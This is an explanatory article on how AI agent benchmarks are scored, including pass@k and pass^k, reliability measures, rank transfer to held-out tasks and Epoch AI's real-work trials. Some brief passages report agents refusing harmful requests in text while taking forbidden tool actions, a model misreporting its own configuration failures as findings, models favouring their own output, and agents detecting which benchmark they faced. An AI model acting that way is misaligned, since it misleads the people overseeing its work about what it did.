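The largest change was on MLE-bench, where 34.2% of entries beat the median human contestant and 13.3% earned a gold medal. This change is the least troubling because a gold medal is a harder standard, and readers who know which standard was used would not be misled. The TAU-bench result is more serious because both rules are reasonable definitions of success, and switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores changed more on tests with many steps than on tests with single answers, although five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

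The proposed remedy is a "rollout card", a package published with each score. It contains the full record of the runs, including those that crashed. It also gives the exact rule used to score them and lists everything the rule left out. Other researchers could then apply a different rule or ask a different question without paying for new runs. In one set of published runs, for example, 4,855 written responses had been scored as safe on a safety benchmark. Masters and colleagues checked the tool calls saved alongside them and found forbidden actions in 1,002 cases (20.6%). In nearly all of these, the agent had refused the harmful request in writing.

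Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't prevent companies from choosing their most flattering measure. A card also wouldn't have corrected HAL's airline records, because it would have preserved the grader's actions along with the agent's.

Papers that introduce agent benchmarks also tend to omit these details. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) scored eight such papers and four papers on older question-answering tests for how fully they described the benchmark, test harness, model settings, costs and failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the others 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the software environment fully enough for someone to recreate it exactly. The sample is small, and Moghadasi stresses that the score measures disclosure, not whether the results are right.

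In October 2026, the Princeton group behind HAL published a survey, *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*. According to Liu, it recommends version control for every benchmark component, so that readers know which tasks, grader and software produced each score. Liu would also add a few figures that most leaderboards could already calculate. Each row would give the share of runs that the grader scored, so the Generalist's entry would have read "30%, with 51% of runs graded". The software would compare cost totals with and without nested calls, show who took each logged action, and list every verdict that changed after a re-grade.

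### How much openness helps

Liu could find HAL's errors only because the HAL team had published its logs and code. Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that outsiders find it harder to check an evaluation when its methods, code and data are private. NIST (2025) urges evaluators to search their logs for cheating and share what they find.

Publishing the code and logs didn't prevent the errors, though, or expose them quickly. HAL's paper and logs came out in October 2025, and Liu's report followed almost eleven months later. Running the published code again would only have repeated the mistakes. Someone had to recalculate each score from the underlying records and compare it with the published one, and few people have a reason to do that for a leaderboard they don't maintain. A researcher who downloaded HAL's logs in the spring also won't see a correction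 added to its website in October, so Liu suggests putting a list of known errors inside the dataset itself.

Publishing logs can also expose a benchmark's tasks and answers to future models. HAL encrypts its logs but publishes the means of decrypting them, which presumably keeps them out of automatically collected training data while still letting researchers read them. For logs that contain trade secrets or personal data, Kirgis and colleagues propose removing the sensitive parts or giving access only to independent evaluators. They want AI companies to release logs on such terms whenever they announce a model. Companies now usually publish in-house scores without logs, so if an error like the ungraded airline runs affected those scores, nobody outside the company could find it.

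## Repeated runs and agent reliability

A run log shows how one attempt went, but a company that deploys an agent will have it attempt similar tasks thousands of times. An average pass rate doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again at a task it has solved once. To find out, researchers run the agent on the same task many times, or change the task slightly and check whether the result changes.

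### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *p* in each run, and one run has no effect on the next. It fails *k* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The chance that all *k* runs succeed is

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

A benchmark averages these chances over its tasks, and the results can differ greatly between agents with the same average pass rate. Suppose agent A completes every task with probability 0.75, while agent B always completes three quarters of the tasks and never completes the rest:

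| Agent | Average pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 99.6% | 32% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Agents A and B would tie on a leaderboard of average pass rates. A is the better choice for a programmer who can test four attempts and keep one that works, but B is better for a company that needs the same request to succeed every time, as long as the company uses it only for tasks it can do.

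Researchers already used pass@k for programming, where tests can pick out a working solution. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced TAU-bench, proposed pass^k because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly for every customer. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o had an average pass rate of about 61%, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had a 61% chance of success on each run, and 61% if it had solved the same tasks on every run. GPT-4o was therefore between agents A and B.

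Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the researchers estimate pass^k from *n* runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded. They calculate the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the measured pass rate of 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

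The choice of measure can affect a score more than the choice of agent. Huang found that scoring tau2-bench runs by pass@4 instead of by single attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. An entrant that counted the best of four attempts would score well above an equally good one that reported its average.

### How errors add up over many steps

The earlier figure of 37% for a 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37) assumes that a single error is fatal. If the agent instead repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 0.01 × (1 − *r*) per step, and

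chance of finishing = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))¹⁰⁰.

An agent that repairs half its errors finishes 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten finishes 90% of the time. For long tasks, learning to repair errors can help as much as making fewer of them. An agent can correct a faulty line of code after a test fails, but some errors, such as sending a wrong email, can't be undone.

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and concluded that failures increase disproportionately as tasks get longer. It cites a 2025 study in which web agents solved 40% to 50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks after a long history of other interactions. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or repeated the same useless actions. Newer models probably do better,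 but the study shows why a success rate on short tasks can be a poor predictor of success on long ones.

### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, record the request and close the support ticket correctly. An agent fails if it tells the guest the request has been added but leaves the booking unchanged.

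Every run starts from a fresh copy of the company's records. At the end, the grader compares the records with the expected result, so the agent can work in any order but fails if it makes an unnecessary change to them. For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks one point in the agent's final message.

Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average pass rate, 65.36%. It passed 91.12% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.25% (128 tasks) in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly equal averages, 37.91% and 37.66%, but Claude passed 13.81% of the tasks in every run and Kimi only 3.16%. Kimi passed more tasks at least once.

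Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, extended the comparison to 18 models. They also revised some scores, including Claude Opus 4.6's average, which is now 32.09%, so it no longer ties with Kimi-K2.6. These are the top seven by average pass rate:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
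| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

The last column uses the published counts of tasks passed in every run. Most of the paper's pass^20 figures are higher because Li and colleagues raise each task's measured pass rate to the 20th power, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.36.

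GPT-6 Astra is fifth by average pass rate but second by the number of tasks it always passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nearly the same average but always passes fewer than half as many tasks. Astra resembles agent B, because it always passes 231 tasks and never passes 147 others. A task that Astra never passes may be beyond its abilities, or Astra may keep producing a sensible solution that the grader rejects, since each task has only one accepted end state. Either way, a company could find such tasks in a trial and give them to someone else.

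Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by cause. On average, in 80% of a model's failed runs, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. This fits the calculation above, in which repairing errors makes a large difference.

Even rare problems outside the agent can lower pass^20 substantially. Li and colleagues count technical faults as failures, so if 1% of runs crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 82%. The simulated customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini, can also affect the results because it sometimes makes things up. In a sample of 1,000 conversations per model, an automatic check flagged about 53 of the customer's replies to GPT-5.4 as unsupported or contradictory, compared with 9 of its replies to Claude Opus 5.

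Human reviewers checked a sample of these flags and agreed with only about half. If half of all the flags were correct and each correctly flagged reply ruined a separate run, GPT-5.4 would lose 2% to 3% of its runs this way, which could lower its pass^20 by about 40%. The real effect is probably smaller, but some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may come from its customers. These customers also always cooperate and never change their minds, so the test may still be easier than real work.

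### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task shows whether an agent's successes are consistent, but an agent can also be undependable in other ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failures can kill. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures, each with a maximum of 1:

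| Dimension | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures, and a combined score for both |
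| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

If *q* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, its outcome consistency is

(2*q* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, as does one that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. For robustness, the researchers divide accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. The combined predictability score, called the Brier score, is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

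Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could make an agent look acceptable even if it causes a disaster in one run out of a hundred.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and the 26 TAU-bench airline tasks that another team had found free of errors, five times each. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword every task in five ways, using typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they made tools fail, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the logs for violations.

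Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where agents have to navigate the open web on their own. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

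Most models coped well with failing tools but differed in how much a simple rewording hurt their performance. In ThinkingBox, by contrast, most failures involved an error from which the agent didn't recover. The results with failing tools probably differ because the Princeton test was much milder. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to their published outline of the program, the software retries each failed call up to three times before it reports an error, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The faults were also mostly temporary, such as a timeout, whereas a ThinkingBox agent often has to change its plan.

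According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version of the paper added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the models in the first draft. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or the models that followed it.

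The team also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of 0 to any task whose runs didn't all succeed or all fail. A task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36, so consistency figures quoted from the draft are too low. It also closed three gaps that had let agents reach GAIA's answers or learn which benchmark they were taking.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

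The researchers intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but across the 15 agents in the tracker, the overall reliability score has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy. Most of this correlation comes from predictability, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

This is because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. Suppose two agents are 90% confident about every answer. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 30%, their Brier scores are 0.83 and 0.43, where higher is better. The more accurate agent seems far more predictable, although neither agent's confidence helps to identify its errors.

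The small rise in reliability is also partly a result of the scale. The agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability only ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Even weak agents score highly on robustness, and an agent gets a perfect score for outcome consistency on any task it always fails, which is why the least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80. A gain of 0.05 in reliability therefore can't be compared directly with a gain of 20 points in accuracy.

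Outcome consistency has also improved. The four most accurate agents have the four highest consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if four in five tasks came out the same way in all five runs and each of the others came out differently in one run. That is much better than a coin toss, but it is still a lot of inconsistency for an agent working without supervision.

The tests are also small. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth nearly 4 points of accuracy. The researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks GPT-5.5 second of 15 on the airline tasks, with a reliability of 0.89, but a different set of 26 tasks might easily change that rank.

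Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough agent would automatically be reliable. They agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but note that current agents are far from that and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. ThinkingBox supports this last point more strongly than their own data do, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost equal averages but very different numbers of perfect records. The evidence that reliability has improved much less than accuracy is weaker, because it depends on how the researchers built the overall score.

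### Which measure a buyer should use

A ranking by average pass rate suits a buyer with many separate tasks, where a failure does little harm or is easy to catch. Rabanser and colleagues give coding assistants as an example, because a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works without human review.

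If the buyer can check results automatically and try again, pass@k is more relevant, but only if the check is accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs and the check wrongly accepts 10% of failed runs. If the buyer retries until the check accepts a result, that result will be correct only 81% of the time (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.81). Retrying is also risky when a failed run makes lasting changes. ThinkingBox restores the records after every attempt, but an airline can't restore its bookings after an agent has canceled the wrong flight. Most companies that would use GPT-5.4 on such work therefore can't achieve its 91% rate for tasks passed at least once.

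A buyer who needs an agent to handle the same few kinds of request without supervision should rank agents by pass^k. A sensible *k* is the number of times the agent would repeat a task before anyone noticed and corrected a failure. Consistency matters much less when every task is new. If agents A and B each receive four random tasks, each has a 32% chance of completing all four. B is the better choice only once the buyer knows which tasks it can do.

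Consistency can be a drawback. Rabanser and colleagues note that someone who wants ideas from an agent doesn't want the same ones every time, and they suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the purpose.

When a single failure can do great damage, buyers should compare agents on serious failures before comparing their success rates. For example, suppose each success is worth $5. One agent succeeds 90% of the time but causes $10,000 of damage in one run out of 1,000, so it loses $5.50 per run on average. Another succeeds only 80% of the time but causes the same damage in one run out of 10,000, so it earns $3 per run on average. Buyers should set a limit on the rate of serious failures, discard the agents that exceed it, and rank the rest by average pass rate or pass^k.

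A single safety score does not show how often an agent commits violations or how severe they are. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 for safety on the airline tasks, but the judging model found violations in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If an agent causes none in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Even with no disasters, the 130 ordinary runs that each model made on the airline tasks could only show that the rate is below about 2.3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a disaster. Those runs would also have to cover a wide range of tasks, since repeating the same 26 tasks shows little about the dangers in others.

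## Whether ranks hold on new tasks

A buyer's own tasks are almost never in the benchmark, so a rank is useful only if the agents would finish in roughly the same order on new tasks. Researchers check this by ranking the same agents on two sets of tasks and measuring how well the two orders agree. Some hold back part of a benchmark for the second ranking, and others use a different benchmark.

### Spearman's rank correlation

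Most of these studies report Spearman's ρ, which Ndzomga also used to compare small sets of tasks with full benchmarks. If *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It runs from 1 for identical orders down to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Here are two possible results for five agents:

| Agent | Rank on old tasks | New tasks, case 1 | New tasks, case 2 |
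|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of *d*² | | 4 | 20 |
| ρ | | 0.8 | 0 |

In case 1, two pairs of adjacent agents each swap places. In case 2, the leader falls to last place and ρ drops to 0, even though the other four agents keep their order. With only five agents, a large change in one agent's rank can decide whether ρ is high or low.

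### The CODS-2025 competition

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a competition with hidden tasks. AssetOpsBench is IBM's benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In one task, the agent has to list the failures that temperature sensors can detect in a chiller, a large cooling machine.

The competition attracted 149 teams, but only 24 named teams scored above zero. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the teams competed only on their scaffolds. They could change how the agent drew up a plan in the planning track and how it carried one out in the execution track. During the competition, the organizers scored entries on 11 tasks and published the scores. Afterwards, they ran each team's best entry in each track on 11 other tasks. The teams got feedback on the first set but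 never saw the wording of the tasks in either set.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams scored on the hidden tasks | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average hidden score | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| ρ between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public scores were a fair guide to the hidden ones, with a correlation of 0.69 (approximate 95% interval 0.36 to 0.87). An appendix to the retrospective gives 0.62, probably because it counts only the 11 teams ranked in both tracks. But the public scores couldn't separate the leaders, because four teams tied for first place. The average score also fell by 11.3 points, or about one and a quarter tasks, from the public tasks to the hidden ones. Luck probably explains some of that fall, because the organizers had picked each team's best public result from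 up to 50 attempts. The hidden tasks may also have been harder.

The execution figure can't show that ranks fail to transfer. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be clearly negative or moderately positive. Yet it is the figure that critics of leaderboards quote, and Patel, Shyalika and colleagues take it to mean that public standing doesn't predict hidden performance.

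Tests this short would also give a low correlation if the ranks transferred perfectly. A team that succeeds 55% of the time has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 11) = 0.15, or 15 points, on 11 independent tasks. Suppose the teams' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each team is exactly as good at the hidden tasks as at the public ones. The expected correlation between the two scores is then only

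10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31,

which is well inside the interval.

The hidden tasks were not very new, either. Most of the published tasks concern the same few chillers, although the retrospective describes the hidden tasks as covering unseen kinds of equipment. One public task is to find all of a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart is to find those in the first week of that month. So even the planning result is evidence only about close variants of the old tasks.

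The hidden scores had little influence on the prizes because they made up only 30% of each track's score, compared with 60% for the public scores. The winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, passed 5 of the 11 hidden tasks in each track. BlueCube passed 6 in planning and 7 in execution, but finished fourth. The organizers meant the last 10% to measure how well answers matched in meaning, but they left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores were out of 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams.

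### Benchmarks with held-out tasks

Newer benchmarks give better evidence because they have more tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tested whether agents can find and repair security flaws that the researchers had planted in real programs. The agents weren't told what the flaws were or where to look. Each of the 11 agents made four attempts at each of 100 public and 150 held-out tasks:

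| Model | Public pass rate (rank) | Held-out pass rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.8% (1) | 63.2% (4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% (2) | 67.0% (tied 1) |
| Muse Wonder | 64.8% (3) | 67.0% (tied 1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.8% (4) | 64.5% (3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.0% (5) | 58.0% (5) |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.5% (6) | 54.2% (6) |
| Hy4 Preview | 52.0% (7) | 44.2% (10) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 46.2% (8) | 45.2% (9) |
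| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.0% (9) | 45.7% (8) |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.0% (10) | 40.7% (11) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41.5% (11) | 47.8% (7) |

Here ρ is 0.82, and the public and held-out scores differ by 2.7 points on average. The top four on the public tasks are also the top four on the held-out tasks, and the next two keep their places. Ranks change only within the top four and the bottom five, where scores are close. A buyer could trust the public ranking of Claude Opus 5.5 above Mistral Large 4, but not its ranking of Gemini 4 Argon above Claude Opus 5.5.

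*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models work in a team and found a similar pattern. The models' published scores on 160 public and 80 held-out tasks give a ρ of about 0.94. The agreement is closer than on CWE-bench partly because the scores are much more spread out, from about 19% to 79%. The top model again changed, from Gemini 4 Argon on the public tasks to GPT-6 Astra on the held-out ones.

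In both studies, the researchers released the public tasks along with the results, so the public and held-out tasks were both new to the agents. The results show how much the order changes when one sample of tasks replaces another, but not what will happen once the public tasks enter training data. Measuring that requires another comparison a year or two later, which the held-out tasks make possible.

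Held-out tasks are less useful when a benchmark is too easy. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), three agents did at least as well on freshly generated engineering problems as on the public ones, so there was no sign of memorization. But the agents scored too close to the maximum on both sets for a reliable ranking.

### Comparing ranks across benchmarks

Agreement is usually lower between different benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bandel and colleagues, the team behind the Open Agent Leaderboard, found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. Bandel's team concluded that current agents are optimized for particular kinds of task and don't generalize robustly. That may be right, but correlations can also be low because the benchmarks measure different skills, or because chance affects the scores on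 one or both.

*AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Models' ranks on it had a correlation (ρ) of 0.67 with their ranks on a general test of reasoning about images, 0.59 with those on a set of science questions and 0.44 with those on a test of reading charts. But across 12 models, ranks on its spatial planning questions had a correlation of 0.895 with ranks on the physical tasks of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark. A test can therefore predict ranks on a benchmark that looks quite different if both require the same skill.

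It isn't always obvious which benchmarks will predict ranks on a new task. *AgentHop* (2026) tests whether agents can answer questions by following citations from one scientific paper to another. Across 16 models, its ranks agreed closely with those on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, and less closely with those on BrowseComp, a test of web research, though most people would probably have guessed the opposite.

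Pooling many benchmarks makes the ranks more stable, as it did for HAL's rankings in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks into a single capability score, and its ranks had a correlation of 0.84 with those of Epoch AI's capability index. The two may share some benchmark results, which would raise the correlation. A pooled rank is also less useful to a buyer who needs an agent for one kind of work.

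### The proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which an IBM-led team published in June 2026, proposes that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity, or how well their ranks carry over to new tasks, instead of by average score. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues would measure it by the correlation between the old and new ranks, and they suggest three tests:

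- **Held-out tasks.** The maintainer splits a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in both parts, and compares the ranks. The researchers consider this the weakest test, so passing it means little, but failing it would be damning.
- **Other task families.** The maintainer ranks agents on all but one kind of task and checks the ranks on the remaining kind. For example, ranks based on chillers and compressors might not hold for hydraulic pumps.
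- **Reworded tasks.** The maintainer paraphrases the request, renames the equipment, describes dates differently or adds irrelevant details. An agent that really solved the original task should solve the new version too.

The researchers ran no new experiment. They rely on earlier papers and 14 unpublished studies that extended AssetOpsBench, and they acknowledge that this evidence is too thin to confirm their position. They do set out what a proper study should find if they are right, and promise to publish their position as refuted if it doesn't:

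1. On at least two of the three tests, ρ between the old and new ranks is below 0.85.
2. In at least 10% of random splits, an agent from the top three drops out of the top five.
3. Agents with higher average scores tend to have less stable ranks, with a correlation above 0.2.
4. The top ten under the new method differs from the top ten by average score, with an overlap below 0.85. (The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.)

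Few critics of leaderboards state such clear conditions, but some of them are too easy to meet. The fourth requires only one change in the top ten, since two lists that share nine agents have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The first doesn't allow for chance. CWE-bench's ρ of 0.82 would count in the researchers' favor, although its agents only changed places with others that had similar scores. A fairer condition would require ρ to be clearly lower than chance alone would make it. The researchers also cite the CODS execution result as partial support for the first condition, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as only suggestive.

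The ranking formula also needs work. A correlation describes a whole ranking, so the researchers need a separate score for each agent:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across the new tests − γ × spread of results across tasks.

They haven't settled on the weights α, β and γ or on the form of the equation. They measure spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of an agent's results. If each task is pass or fail, an agent that passes 70% of its tasks has a spread of 1, while one that passes 20% has a spread of 0. The formula would then penalize the better agent but not the worse one. Partial credit would avoid this extreme result. A buyer with results from all three tests could also skip the formula and look at which agent did best on the tasks most like their own.

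### What happened with image classifiers

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that when the data changed modestly, the accuracy of image classifiers fell but their order stayed almost exactly the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* wrongly cites this study as evidence that such changes make ranks fall.

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for nearly ten years. Recht and colleagues suspected that this had inflated the scores, so they built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. The best ImageNet model dropped to third and the fourth-best rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

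On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to a simple function of the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score about 57.5%, so the better model's lead would grow slightly. If the later models had mainly learned the quirks of the old test, their lead would have shrunk. The most likely cause of the lower scores was a small difference in how people selected the images. When the researchers used only the images that the most workers matched to the label, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

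Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size. The main ImageNet-era model designs ranked in exactly the same order on it as on ImageNet. However, the researchers first retrained the models on the new data, which a company that buys an agent usually can't do.

These results change how to read reports that agents' scores fell when the tasks changed. For example, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report that pass rates on PHMForge, the machine-maintenance benchmark, fell from 84.1% for bearings to 42.7% for motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the vague wording of real operators. These drops are good reasons to distrust the scores, but they don't show whether the agents' order changed.

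### When agents should keep their order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy could change so much without affecting the order. Suppose each classifier has a single skill level *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between skill and difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

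where Φ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1 and always rises as the number rises. If all images have difficulty 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69%. If all have difficulty 1, they score 50% and 31%. A more skilled classifier always comes out ahead, however hard the images are. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

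By the same reasoning, agents should keep their order when new tasks are easier or harder versions of the old ones, apart from random changes among agents of similar skill. Their order may change when the new tasks depend on a different skill. Wu and colleagues' data show both cases. The public and held-out sets of their benchmark have the same mix of eight aspects of teamwork, which helps explain why the two sets agree closely. The six best models overall are also the six best at sharing and seeking information.

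On handling conflict, where a teammate threatens to leave unless it gets its way, the agents' ranking is almost unrelated to their overall ranking (ρ is about −0.2). Nemotron 3 Ultra, 17th of 18 overall, has the highest score at 53%, while Claude Opus 5.5, fourth overall, scores 8%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A company choosing an agent to negotiate would learn very little from the overall ranking.

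Agents probably have more of these separate skills than image classifiers do. The classifiers all did the same job and had mostly learned it from the same images, whereas agents have different scaffolds, and their makers train them for different tools and kinds of work. CWE-bench gives only weak evidence that agents have different strengths. Four models each lead at least one of its ten classes of security flaw, but each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so four equally good models would probably share the lead in much the same way.

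Ranks could also change because the models behind agents may have memorized some of a benchmark's solutions, some models more than others. The score of the model that gained most from this would fall furthest on new tasks, even if those tasks required exactly the same skills. Recht and colleagues found that years of tuning against a test hadn't disrupted the classifiers' ranking, but the test images were not part of their standard training data.

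## Leaderboard ranks compared with real work

Researchers write benchmark tasks, even hidden ones, so that a grader can score them. Work for an employer often comes with vague instructions and scattered background material, and only the people who will use the result can say if it is good enough. A few groups have given agents such work, or asked the people who would normally accept it to judge what agents produced.

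### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

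*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains these percentages. Graders check each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the score is the percentage of criteria it meets. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at 100%, so a score of 65% is a failed task. It also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the model may have met only the easier criteria.

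In an earlier round, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

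The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to carry out a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

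Hong saw similar weaknesses in November. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a preference that could bias leaderboards that use models to judge open-ended work. The models did best at data center analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

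### How much one employer's tasks can show

With so few tasks, a gap of 17 points could be partly luck. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. On a test with 11 tasks, like the October round, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is

2.23 × 25 / √11 = 17 points.

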